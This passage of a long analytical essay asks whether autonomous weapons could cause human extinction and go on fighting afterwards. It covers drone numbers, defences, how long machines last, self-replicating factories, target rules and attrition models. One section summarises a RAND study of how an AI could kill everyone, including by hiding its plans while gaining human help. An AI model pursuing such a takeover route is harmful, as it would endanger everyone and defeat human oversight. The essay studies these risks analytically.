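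This forecast proved too low. Ferguson (2025) cites a 2023 Washington Post report about a Russian effort to build 6,000 attack drones with Iranian help, three times as many as Janes had expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there were certainly tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes governments and armed groups racing to mass-produce drones.

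None of these figures is a production total for 2025 or 2026, which would be the proper test. Russia's 6,000 was a target, and Scharre's number covers all drones in use, including surveillance drones. Janes may also have had larger and more expensive aircraft in mind than the small drones now common at the front. Even so, the forecast of 2,000 attack drones is now weak evidence. The chapter itself warned that demand could grow quickly if states began to prepare for war with an equal instead of fighting insurgents. It also mentions that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones.

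Limited production is still a strong argument against extinction, but it is now a weak one against a global catastrophe. Suppose that Janes was wrong by a factor of a thousand. On Aguirre's assumptions, two million attack drones in a decade would be enough to kill a million people, so the chapter's doubts about a global catastrophe would be much weaker. Killing everyone would take 8,000 times as many drones.

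Another reason to be cautious about the numbers from Ukraine is that, according to Scharre, people steer most of those drones by remote control and the drones do not really cooperate with each other. Piloted drones could not fight a war after human extinction, so the relevant number is how many drones can find targets by themselves, which is presumably much smaller.

### The dispute over defences

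Much of the public argument about defence goes back to *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017 by the Future of Life Institute with AI researcher Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Russell wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want", a line quoted in the US government publication *Drone Swarms*. Killing on a large scale with rifles takes many people because each rifle needs someone to fire it, while one person could launch a million autonomous drones.

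Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied the following month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017). He called the film good propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. But as Mind Matters (2018) reports, he objected to four assumptions behind the story: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military drones away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

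Scharre pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film, and that larger drones blowing holes in the walls would call for more than one layer of defence.

Max Tegmark, Russell, Ariel Conn and Aguirre published a detailed rebuttal in January 2018. They argued that countries could have good reasons to build large drone armies, that defending against drones is not easy, and that terrorists could get enough of them for a coordinated attack. Turchin agrees with them about defence. He argues that good protection is possible only for a few people and for a short time, and that defences tend to arrive late and cost more than the weapons they are meant to stop. His example is anti-ballistic missile defence, which appeared decades after the missiles and which he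 considers expensive and ineffective. He also mentions an attack on a Russian base in Syria by 31 homemade drones, which cost about $200 each and did millions of dollars' worth of damage. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell says he expects some kind of countermeasures, perhaps electromagnetic weapons or clouds of defending drones, but doubts they would be enough against swarms of millions of drones.

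The war in Ukraine provides evidence for both sides. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay from July 2026, says that jamming, nets, guns, missiles and interceptor drones now stop most drones before they reach their targets, but that drones still cause 80% of the casualties. So Scharre was right that effective defences would be developed, and his critics were right that these would not prevent killing on a large scale. Cost can favour either the attacker or the defender. The essay criticises the United States for spending millions of dollars to intercept drones with five-figure prices, but nets and wire are cheap.

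Ukraine is an imperfect test of the argument, though. Many of the casualties are soldiers at the front, who have to stay within reach of the enemy, unlike civilians far away. On the other hand, some of the defences work only against drones guided by a pilot or a satellite signal, and an autonomous drone could fly without the pilot. Better autonomy would probably help the attacker until the defenders adapted.

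The people in this dispute were arguing about massacres and weapons of mass destruction, so none of them had to settle what would count as a successful defence against extinction. A city's defence has failed if 5% of a large swarm gets through, because thousands of people may die, but preventing extinction only requires a single community somewhere to hold out.

### The last survivors

Killing 99.9% of humanity would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would leave 8 million people alive. The hardest part of arguing that any weapon could cause extinction is therefore explaining how it would kill the last survivors.

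Suppose that an attack comes in waves, that each wave sends one drone after every living person, and that half of the drones fail, as Aguirre assumed. Nearly 8 million people are left after ten waves and about 7,600 after 20. It takes 33 waves before the expected number of survivors falls below one. The later waves need few drones, so in this calculation they cost very little. The calculation is unrealistic, though, because it gives every survivor the same 50% chance of dying in each wave. Someone who survives 20 waves is probably somewhere drones rarely come. If one person in a million is out of reach, 8,000 people survive, no matter how many drones the attacker has.

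Turchin estimates that a few thousand people would have high-quality protection. He uses the number to show how exposed the other billions would be, which is reasonable when discussing a global catastrophe, but the few thousand matter more to whether humanity goes extinct. He considers three kinds of refuge. People in sealed underground bunkers could hold out for months, but they need air, and the bunkers would be targets for other weapons in a war. Submarines are the best-protected refuges ever built, and their crews can live for six months or more without help from the surface, although underwater drones might hunt them. The most remote islands may be too far away for drones to reach. A solar-powered drone could operate for a long time on land, but it would have to sit idle for most of that time and could not cross an ocean.

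Islands look like the strongest of the three refuges because islanders can feed themselves by fishing and farming, whereas people in a bunker or a submarine eventually have to come out.

Turchin notes that people who survived in these refuges for a few years would still have to rebuild civilization from scratch, and they might fail. A submarine crew is small and usually mostly male, so it might not be able to found a lasting population. But if the survivors died out decades later from hunger or bad luck, the robots would have caused a collapse and something else would have killed the last people.

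The best argument for Turchin's view that drones are most dangerous in combination with other weapons is that people who survive one disaster may be killed by another. If one person in a thousand survived each of three disasters, and chance alone decided who survived, about eight people worldwide would survive all three. This overstates the danger because the same people would tend to survive each disaster. People on a remote island, for example, would be far from the drones, the nuclear targets and infected travellers.

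An attacker would also have trouble knowing when it had killed everyone. Nobody has a complete list of the people alive today, let alone of where they would be after a world war, and a drone's failure to find anyone in a valley wouldn't prove that the valley was empty. The search would have to continue over land and sea until either the people were all dead or the machines stopped working. The drones' batteries and moving parts would wear out during the search, while survivors on islands could raise children.

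## How long machines could run without people

Machines that hunted down the last survivors, or went on to fight each other, would have to keep working after the mechanics, fuel truck drivers and power station crews had died. The same problem comes up in research on whether an AI could kill everyone.

### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it by looking for one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

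They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because there are too few to irradiate all the farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to deal with communities that had cut themselves off. Carbon dioxide would not warm the climate enough to cause extinction, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year.

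Vermeer thinks such an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, win people's help while hiding its plans, and be able to carry on without people. In the disease scenario, the AI might use drones to spray a virus. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgment that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

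Vermeer writes that an AI without all four capabilities would fail. Extinction through greenhouse gases looks like an exception, because the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet after the AI that released them had stopped working. The Sociable lists separate requirements for this route, and survival without human maintainers isn't among them. The heat might therefore kill the last people long after the last robot had broken down, in which case no machine war would follow.

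Critics of the RAND study object that an AI already in control of society could make people run the power stations while it spent centuries building robots to replace them. This is a fair objection to RAND's doubts about extinction, but the AI would still have to solve the maintenance problem by finishing its robot workforce before it killed the last engineer. If one AI controlled all the machines, there would also be less reason for them to fight each other.

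A war or a pandemic would leave people no time to prepare the machines, so the machines would have to run with whatever they had when people stopped maintaining them.

### What would stop first

Most mains electricity would probably fail within days or weeks. Gas power stations need a steady supply through pipelines, coal stations would use up the coal stored on site, and nuclear reactors normally shut down when the grid around them fails. Dams, wind turbines and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, so some might feed a local network for longer. But when a tree falls on a power line, automatic switches disconnect the line, and somebody usually has to clear the tree before the power can come back.

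Armies keep large stocks of fuel, but a robot vehicle can use them only if it can reach the depot and work the pump. Petrol also goes stale in months, and diesel eventually degrades too. Small battery drones are more limited, because without a working charger each can make only one more short flight.

A machine with its own solar panel avoids both problems, but its battery becomes the weak point. Lithium batteries lose capacity as they age, even when unused, and few would be much use after 20 years outdoors. Bearings lose their grease, and rubber seals crack. Chips have no moving parts and can last for decades, but the solder joints around them crack with repeated heating and cooling, and some kinds of memory slowly lose their data.

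The Mars rover Opportunity shows how long a machine can last without repair. NASA planned for it to work for about 90 days after it landed in 2004, and it worked for more than 14 years, until a dust storm in 2018 cut off its sunlight. But it was an expensive machine on a planet too dry to rust it, and people on Earth spent those years finding ways around its faults. It also drove only about 45 km, or roughly nine metres a day, and a weapon that moved so little would rarely meet an enemy.

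### How fast an army would shrink

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a larger force might last. Suppose that machines break down at random, at the same average rate however old they are, and that nobody repairs them. If N0 machines start out and each runs for M hours on average before it fails, the expected number still working after t hours of use is:

N(t) = N0 × e^(−t/M)

If 10,000 machines run continuously and fail at a constant rate, with an average time to failure of 1,000 hours, half are expected to have failed after 693 hours, or 29 days. The expected number still running falls to one after 1,000 × ln(10,000) hours, which is about 9,200 hours, or 384 days.

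The 1,000 hours is a round number for illustration, and how long the army lasts is proportional to it. At 100 hours the army lasts 38 days, and at 10,000 hours it lasts ten and a half years. The size of the army matters much less. At 1,000 hours, ten million machines would last 672 days, not quite twice as long as 10,000 machines, because half of them fail every 29 days, however many there are.

The formula overestimates how long the last few machines would run, because it assumes that a machine is as reliable after 5,000 hours of use as when it was new. Real machines wear out, and machines of the same model tend to wear out in the same parts. If the risk of failure rises steadily with use and the average life stays at 1,000 hours, the last of the 10,000 machines stops after about 3,400 hours, or 143 days.

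### Why idle weapons last longer

A machine that is switched off uses no fuel and puts no wear on its motors. If each machine in the first example ran only 1% of the time, the 9,200 hours of use would take about 105 years. This figure ignores the decay of idle machines, so the last column of the table adds a constant risk of failure from age alone, set so that a machine that never moved would last ten years on average.

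| Share of time in use | Time until one of 10,000 is left, with no decay | The same, with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 384 days | 379 days |
| 1% | 105 years | 49 years |
| 0.1% | 1,051 years | 85 years |

Machines in constant use wear out before decay makes almost any difference. Decay is the main limit on the lifespan of machines that are nearly always idle, so using them even less adds little. The best way to make a weapon last is to leave out as many parts that decay as possible. Landmine makers do roughly this, since mines have no motor and many have no battery.

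But leaving machines dormant doesn't increase the total amount of fighting an army can do. Ten thousand machines that average 1,000 hours of use each have ten million hours in total, whether they use them over a year or a century. If two neighbouring machines each woke at random for 1% of the time, they would be awake together for about 53 minutes a year. A designer could get around this by leaving a small sensor on, so that the weapon wakes when something moves, but if every weapon waited this way, none would move and wake the others.

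These figures leave out combat losses, which would shorten the life of the active machines most.

### What repair would take

If robots could fix a share f of all breakdowns, the average life of a machine would rise from M to M/(1 − f). If they fixed nine breakdowns in ten, the average life would be ten times as long, and the 10,000 machines in constant use would last ten and a half years. If they fixed 99 in 100, the machines would last 105 years. These figures assume that the spare parts never run out and that the repair robots don't break down themselves.

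*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves without people. Some are routine maintenance, such as finding faults, repairing damage and keeping spare parts in stock. Others are much larger undertakings, such as finding and refining raw materials or keeping chip factories running. The list also includes communication between machines and rules of conduct among AIs. A battlefield robot that can change another robot's wheel has part of what is needed, but it still depends on a supply of new wheels.

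To estimate how hard this would be, Yamakawa asked several language models to rate each technology from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means a few months to several years of work, and 5 means it may take more than a century. The models rated the technologies in four situations: with people on hand, with people helping from a distance, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. Yamakawa concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably.

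The estimate of a century is weak because language models supplied the ratings and much of the original list, and nobody built or measured anything. The models may have repeated what people generally write about robots. Yamakawa more or less intended this, since he describes the method as using the models' common sense. The conclusion about human help is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact ratings. Machines could become self-sufficient far more easily while there were still people to build the factories and correct mistakes. If they weren't self-sufficient when the last person died, they would have to do the remaining work alone while they were wearing out.

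Yamakawa also points out that people might deliberately delay making AI self-sufficient, since an AI that depends on human labor has a reason to bargain with people. He lists military use among the reasons to make AI self-sufficient, because a machine on a battlefield or in the deep sea may need to maintain itself.

### Factories that copy themselves

Machines that could build their own replacements would not depend on repair forever. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of this in the mid-twentieth century. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up parts one at a time, puts back any it doesn't need, and joins the rest together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

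A self-reproducing machine only has to copy its tape at the last step, so the tape needs no description of itself. This answers the old objection that the machine would need a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end. But somebody has to supply the spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) uses the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot to show how ready-made parts can make the problem trivial.

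*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1980 NASA summer study in which a small team tried to design a factory that would start with soil as its raw material. According to the book, the organisers had meant to avoid self-replicating machines because the subject was too controversial. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, arrived in the third week and insisted on it, and four participants broke away to form their own team. Frosch had a good argument from an earlier NASA workshop, which estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while machinery that could copy itself would take less than 20 years.

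The team's design also began with 100 tonnes, delivered to the Moon as a "seed". Mining robots would bring soil to a chemical plant, workshops would turn the products into parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a roof of solar cells. In one working year the factory would make its own weight in new machinery. *Feasibility*, the study's engineering chapter, calculates that if each factory copied itself once every working year, there would be 131,072 of them after 18 working years, or 36 calendar years, and they could make 13 million tonnes of goods a year. If all the factories worked together on each new one, they could make 3.7 billion tonnes a year, which the team compared to the output of all human industry.

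One assumption about teamwork changes the answer by a factor of 280, so neither number is very useful as a forecast. The team presented the design as a proof of principle and described its figures as crude estimates. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team judged that the Moon's raw materials were probably sufficient and urged NASA to have a factory working there early in the twenty-first century. New leaders at NASA chose not to fund it.

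### The parts a factory cannot make

The NASA team called its central problem "closure", the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply for itself. A factory that can make all its parts except one kind of bearing will stop when the bearings run out. If it adds a machine to make bearings, it must also be able to make that machine's parts.

The team gave a condition for this process to end. If each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds of part in the equipment that makes it, a factory that starts with n kinds needs n + rn + r²n + … kinds in total. This total is n/(1 − r) if r is less than one, and grows without limit otherwise. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up with 10,000 if r = 0.9 and 100,000 if r = 0.99. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so full closure is possible at that size. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient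 "machine economy" could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories could reach 90–96% closure. The rest would be "vitamin parts", which are hard to make but needed only in small amounts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those factories made other products and didn't have to copy themselves, so even 90% may be too high for a self-copying machine.

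Suppose a one-tonne machine could make 96% of a copy of itself by weight (96% closure). Each copy would need 40 kg of stored parts, so 100 tonnes would be enough for 2,500 copies. At 90% closure, the same store would be enough for 1,000. If the number of machines doubled every year, starting from one, they would use up the parts for 2,500 copies in a little over 11 years. A store ten times as large would add only about three years.

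The supply of parts would last much longer if the machines only replaced losses. A force of 100 machines, each lasting five years, would need 20 new ones a year, and the store would supply them for 125 years. Reusing chips from wrecks could extend that. But the stored parts would also age, and after a century many might not work.

Percentages by weight also understate the gap. The missing 40 kg would probably include the chips and sensors, and the other 960 kg would not work without them.

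Raw materials show a similar pattern. The NASA team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of the material for each kilogram of new machinery from 2 to 14 kg of lunar soil. Getting all of it would take 45 kg of soil for a factory designed around 18 common elements, and nearly 3,000 kg for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. Machines on Earth could get materials more easily, because a ruined city contains plenty of refined steel and copper, but they would still struggle to make a modern chip from what they salvaged.

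*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, describes a lunar machine that would do without modern chips and might one day make its own electronics. Ellery's group wants to print these as vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, all available on the Moon. An ordinary computer made from tubes would be enormous, so the group plans to use small circuits that imitate networks of nerve cells. A circuit with two artificial neurons has steered a desktop robot around obstacles. A weapon would need to do much more, such as tell an enemy vehicle from a wrecked one.

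Simplifying a machine can raise its closure, the share of its own parts that it can make, but a simpler machine may be a poor weapon. Military robots tend to be complex because armies want the best sensors and processors they can buy, and can rely on an industry of millions of people to supply them. If these robots kept running after people died out, they would be among the machines least able to build copies of themselves.

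### Copying errors and evolution

If machines ever reached full closure, natural selection might begin to change them. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) describe in *Robot Evolution* how robots could inherit differences. A file that works like DNA describes each robot's body and often its control program. The system makes a new robot's file by mixing two parents' files or changing one at random.

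Laboratories have done parts of this. Several have built successive generations of physical robots, and a project in Bristol did so without people assembling them. But when Eiben and colleagues were writing, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so robot arms had to add ready-made components to the printed bodies. Like von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, these robots depended on a stock of spare parts, which people had to replenish.

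In the laboratory, researchers change the files on purpose. In an abandoned factory, changes would come from copying errors, and their number would depend on how carefully the machines copied. The NASA team estimated that it would take 272 billion bits to describe its seed factory. Ellery and Eiben give typical error rates for spacecraft communications, and the two sets of figures together give the number of errors in each new factory:

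| Errors per bit copied | Errors in each new factory |
|---|---|
| One in a million (typical) | 272,000 |
| One in a billion (routinely achievable) | 272 |
| One in a million billion (desirable) | 0.0003, or one error in about 3,700 copies |

The simplest way to reduce errors is to keep three copies of the file and take a majority vote on every bit. A mistake then gets through only if two copies are wrong in the same place. With an error rate of one in a million per bit, this happens about three times in a trillion bits, which leaves a little less than one error per factory. Better codes give the same protection with less memory. None reduces the error rate to zero, and Ellery and Eiben accept that error correction might only slow evolution down. They also suggest a counter that stops a line of machines from reproducing after a set number of generations.

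Copying errors don't necessarily make self-copying machines evolve. Most random changes to a complicated machine do nothing or break it. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, in which some programs could copy themselves but could not evolve, because every possible change stopped the copying. They think engineers might be able to build real machines with the same property, so that copying errors would produce some defective machines but no new kinds.

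Evolution also needs many generations, and a factory that takes a year to copy itself is slow compared with bacteria, which can divide in under an hour. The store of parts for 2,500 copies would last only about 11 doublings. A dog breeder could make some changes in 11 generations by choosing the parents, but rare accidents and blind selection would achieve very little in that time. Machines that depended on stored parts would probably run out of them before they had changed much, so substantial evolution would need complete or nearly complete closure.

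Eiben and colleagues focus on the danger to living people. They argue that evolving robots could do serious harm without human-level intelligence, since ants and wasps achieve a lot through numbers and cooperation. Robots might multiply like locusts and use up energy and materials. They might also get better at their task in harmful ways, such as dismantling houses for the stone, or become so much more capable than people that they took control. Eiben and colleagues accept that these worries may seem far-fetched now, but argue for considering them before the technology matures. That seems reasonable, since the technology would be hard to withdraw.

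After human extinction, no one would be left to care about the houses, but the locust problem would remain. The machines would end up competing with each other for scarce resources.

The main safeguard in *Robot Evolution* is to allow reproduction only at a central facility, where people can test new robots and shut the process down with a kill switch. After human extinction, nobody would be left to press the switch. Ellery and Eiben also propose a control that would work without people present. Their lunar factories would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people would ship salt from Earth. Without it, the factories could not make some of their magnets, sensors and plastics. If humanity died out, the shipments would stop and the factories would eventually run down. Withholding salt wouldn't work on Earth, where it is abundant, but military robots already depend on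 advanced chips in much the same way.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, so weapons would last only if they helped a machine to get or keep what it needs. In *The Invincible*, Lem's characters guess that the small, simple machines won, and needing less material and energy to build would probably be an advantage in reality too. A line of robots that lost its weapons and put the metal into solar panels would multiply faster than its armed neighbours, but those neighbours could then take the panels by force.

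## Why weapons with fixed orders would keep fighting

Machines that outlived their makers could fight without evolving first, because they would still have the orders they had when the last person died. The most important part of a fixed-order weapon is its target rule, the test it applies to whatever its sensors detect.

### Three target rules

Although "attack people" is the most frightening rule for anyone alive, a weapon following it would have no targets once everyone was dead. It might sometimes target a deer by mistake if its sensor detects body heat, but two armies of such weapons could share a field for years without firing at each other.

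Under a second rule, a weapon attacks anything that does not give a friendly signal. Its targets include every machine on the other side, as well as driverless tractors. The rule would still apply after human extinction because it does not refer to people.

A third rule is to attack a listed type of enemy equipment, such as a particular model of tank. The fighting then lasts as long as the equipment does, or a little longer, because a weapon may waste ammunition on a wreck that still looks like a tank. The list also may not distinguish the two sides well. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use T-72 tanks.

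| Target rule | Targets after human extinction | What ends the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Attack people | None, apart from mistakes | It never starts |
| Attack anything without a friendly signal | Every enemy machine, and perhaps friendly ones | One side wins, or the machines run down |
| Attack a listed type of equipment | Machines of that type | The listed equipment runs out |

Some landmines already follow a rule that applies whether or not people are present. Human Rights Watch, in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), asked the US government about reports that its forces had dropped BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. US Central Command declined to comment to CBS News, which could not verify the pictures. A weapons specialist told CBS News that a large vehicle sets off this mine by disturbing its magnetic field, and that other types of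 vehicle might too. The trigger does not depend on whose vehicle it is or whether anyone is driving, so a robot truck could set it off as a crewed tank would.

### Friendly signals and expired codes

The second rule depends on identification friend or foe (IFF). A missile battery or aircraft sends out a coded radio challenge. Equipment on a friendly aircraft computes the reply from a shared secret key and sends it back. Armed forces typically change the keys every day so that captured equipment soon becomes useless.

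An aircraft that correctly answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is probably friendly, but a failure to answer is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, because it may be neutral or have broken equipment. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed.

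Nobody would issue new keys for identifying friendly machines after human extinction. If the machines kept using their last key, they could recognise their own side until the radios wore out, and the war would continue between the same sides. If the keys expired and the radios stopped responding to identification requests, no machine could identify itself as a friend. Weapons ordered to attack anything without a friendly signal would then attack the nearest machines, which would mostly be from their own side. But if they were ordered to hold fire whenever identification was unavailable, the war would end when the keys expired.

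Clock drift could cause trouble before that. Sets that change keys by the time of day need their clocks to match, and a quartz clock with an error of one part in a million drifts by about 30 seconds a year. If nobody corrected the clocks, the machines would fail to recognise each other around each change of key, for a little longer every year.

Armies have a strong reason to choose the cautious setting, since they don't want their own weapons shooting at them. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office on landmines in the 1991 Gulf War, found that some American commanders were reluctant to use mines in areas that US or allied forces might have to cross, for fear of killing their own side. Weapons could still start attacking one another indiscriminately after the codes expired, but only if a designer had overlooked the problem or accepted the risk.

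### Weapons that outlast their orders

Landmines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The number in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, because people were returning home and setting off mines that were already there. A weapon that waits for its targets does damage only when they come near it, and after human extinction very few would.

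The number of such weapons may be growing. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, and that Ukraine has used new types of antipersonnel mines that drones can deliver. Drones can lay mines where the other side's robots drive, but a person has to reload the drones.

Sea mines from the recent war between the United States and Iran show how little a peace agreement affects weapons already in place. A week after an interim deal in June 2026, the United Nations shipping agency estimated that about 80 mines lay in the usual lanes through the Strait of Hormuz (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*). Iran was supposed to remove them. On 27 August, more than four months after US forces began preparing to clear the lanes, the American commander in the region said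 they had done so (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). *Ορμούζ*, a Greek article on reporter.gr based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that allied officials doubted American claims of success, thought 80 to 150 mines might remain, and warned that currents could have moved some of them. Nobody outside Iran seems to know how many mines there were originally.

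Radar-seeking loitering weapons search for their targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives into a radar when it detects one, without a human choosing that particular radar. This is an example of the third target rule. But the Harpy would be poorly suited to a long machine war, because it flies for only a few hours, destroys itself when it attacks, and can find a radar only while the radar is transmitting. Few radars would still be transmitting a month after the power stations stopped, and nobody would be there to launch another Harpy.

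All of these weapons outlast the people who gave the orders by accident, or at least as a side effect. The Soviet Union built one system, Perimeter, specifically for the case in which its leaders were dead. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked:

1. In a crisis, officials switched it on.
2. It used seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions.
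3. If it found them, it tried to contact political and military leaders.
4. If it could not reach them, it concluded that the time had come to retaliate.

In most published accounts, Perimeter's last step gave a small crew in a protected bunker the authority to launch, so the system was not fully automatic. Some writers have suggested that it also had a mode with no crew, but nobody has publicly proved this. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says that Perimeter came online in 1985. Both articles rely on the same Wired story, whose main source was a retired colonel, Valery Yarynich, so they don't confirm each other. Whether Perimeter still works, and in what form, is uncertain.

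If Yarynich was right, Perimeter could not fire after human extinction, because it needed officials to turn it on and people to complete the launch. A fully automatic version could fire, but it would send only one set of missiles at targets chosen in advance. It might help cause human extinction, but it could not sustain a war afterwards.

When Perimeter lost contact with its commanders, it moved a step closer to attacking, because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. Many drones instead land or fly home when they lose contact with their operator. Generals who feared a surprise attack on their headquarters might want a robot army to follow Perimeter's rule, and the silence after human extinction would then trigger an attack.

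### How reliable stop orders are

The opposite kind of order makes a weapon shut down unless somebody renews the order. The best evidence of how well this works is from American mines with timers. US forces used about 118,000 of them in the Gulf War. Soldiers could set them to blow themselves up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer failed, the battery was supposed to run out within 120 days, disabling the mine.

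*Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 international agreement, sets failure limits for antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. The US Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, which newer guidance has replaced, claimed that an American mine had only a 6 in a million chance of still being active after its set period. The US Army's own field manual expressed less confidence in these mines. The table applies each rate to the 118,000 mines from the Gulf War.

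| Rate | Share of mines | Number out of 118,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit: not self-destructed after 30 days | 10% | 11,800 |
| Army manual: fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% | 2,360–5,900 |
| Legal limit: still working after 120 days | 0.1% | 118 |
| Official claim: fail to self-destruct | 0.01% | 12 |
| Official claim: still active after the set period | 0.0006% | Fewer than 1 |

After the war, a contractor cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield and reported finding 1,977 of these mines, although the official failure rate implied about 12 in the whole war. The Department of Defense objected that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded weapons. It was right to question the data, because the contractor counted 746 mines of one type when US forces had reported firing only 432. But excluding that type still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the number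 implied by the official rate. The total is also roughly what one would expect from the Army manual.

These mines had failed to blow up on time, but they may not have been able to detect a vehicle. In official tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, none was live afterward. In a separate test of one mine system, 66 out of 564 mines failed, but 24 of those had never armed and only one was a dud that could explode. A mine with a dead battery is dangerous to a child who picks it up, but it won't go off when a robot passes. For a machine war, the legal limit of one in 1,000 is probably a better guide than the number of duds in Kuwait.

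If robots met the same standard, two armies of 10,000 would each have about ten working machines after four months. At a 5% failure rate, each would have 500. An imperfect stop order could therefore still make the war much smaller, provided that the failures are independent. Mine timers mostly fail one at a time, but a single bug could prevent all the robots running the same software from shutting down.

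The mine's backup would not work for every robot, because it depends on a battery that nothing recharges. A robot with a solar panel could start up again each morning. According to *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a small self-charging drone might cover about 10 km a day. To stop for good, it would need a clock that kept counting when the power was low, or a part designed to wear out.

If humans died out, remote control would be a weaker safeguard than a self-destruct timer. Interim guidance from the Department of War (2025), the new name of the US Department of Defense, requires all American landmines to be able to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also allows the armed forces to buy systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. A minefield of that kind would stay in whatever state the last operator left it, unless it also had a timer.

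### How long a battle lasts

Suppose that the stop orders fail and two robot armies go on fighting. A simple model of attrition gives some idea of how long they could last. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed it during the First World War with air combat in mind. If A and B are the numbers of machines on each side, then:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here a is the number of B's machines that one of A's machines destroys in a month, and b is the number of A's machines that one of B's destroys. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) solves the equations by dividing one equation by the other, which removes time and shows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. An army's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its machines.

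If an army of 1,000 machines fights an army of 800 equally capable machines, it has 600 left when the other is destroyed, because 1,000² − 800² = 600². If each machine destroys an enemy every 20 months on average (a = b = 0.05), the battle takes about 22 months. The 600 surviving machines then have no targets, so the fighting ends without an order to stop.

Breakdowns would leave the larger army with fewer machines, but they would not change when the smaller army runs out. If 10% of the machines on each side also broke down each month, the smaller army would still disappear after 22 months, but only 67 of the larger army's machines would be left.

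Evenly matched armies last longest. Two armies of 1,000 machines that never broke down would shrink at the same rate, and each would take eleven and a half years to fall below one. A real battle between equal armies would probably end sooner, because chance would give one side a lead that would then grow.

The equations assume that every machine can fire at the enemy all the time. Without commanders, an army might not stay together well enough to do this. If the 1,000 machines arrived as two separate groups of 500, the army of 800 would beat both and have 374 left, so the weaker side would win. MacKay also notes that the model fits records of real battles such as Kursk rather badly, perhaps because those battles were really many small engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that real outcomes are often unpredictable, while Lanchester's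 equations always give the same winner. The model is useful here for showing which conditions would keep a war going, but much less so for predicting dates.

### Adding factories

Lanchester's basic model has no reinforcements, so it can only describe an army that shrinks. A long war needs new machines. Suppose that each side has a factory that makes p machines a month, that the two sides' machines are equally good, and that a share f of them breaks down each month:

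dA/dt = p − aB − fA

dB/dt = p − aA − fB

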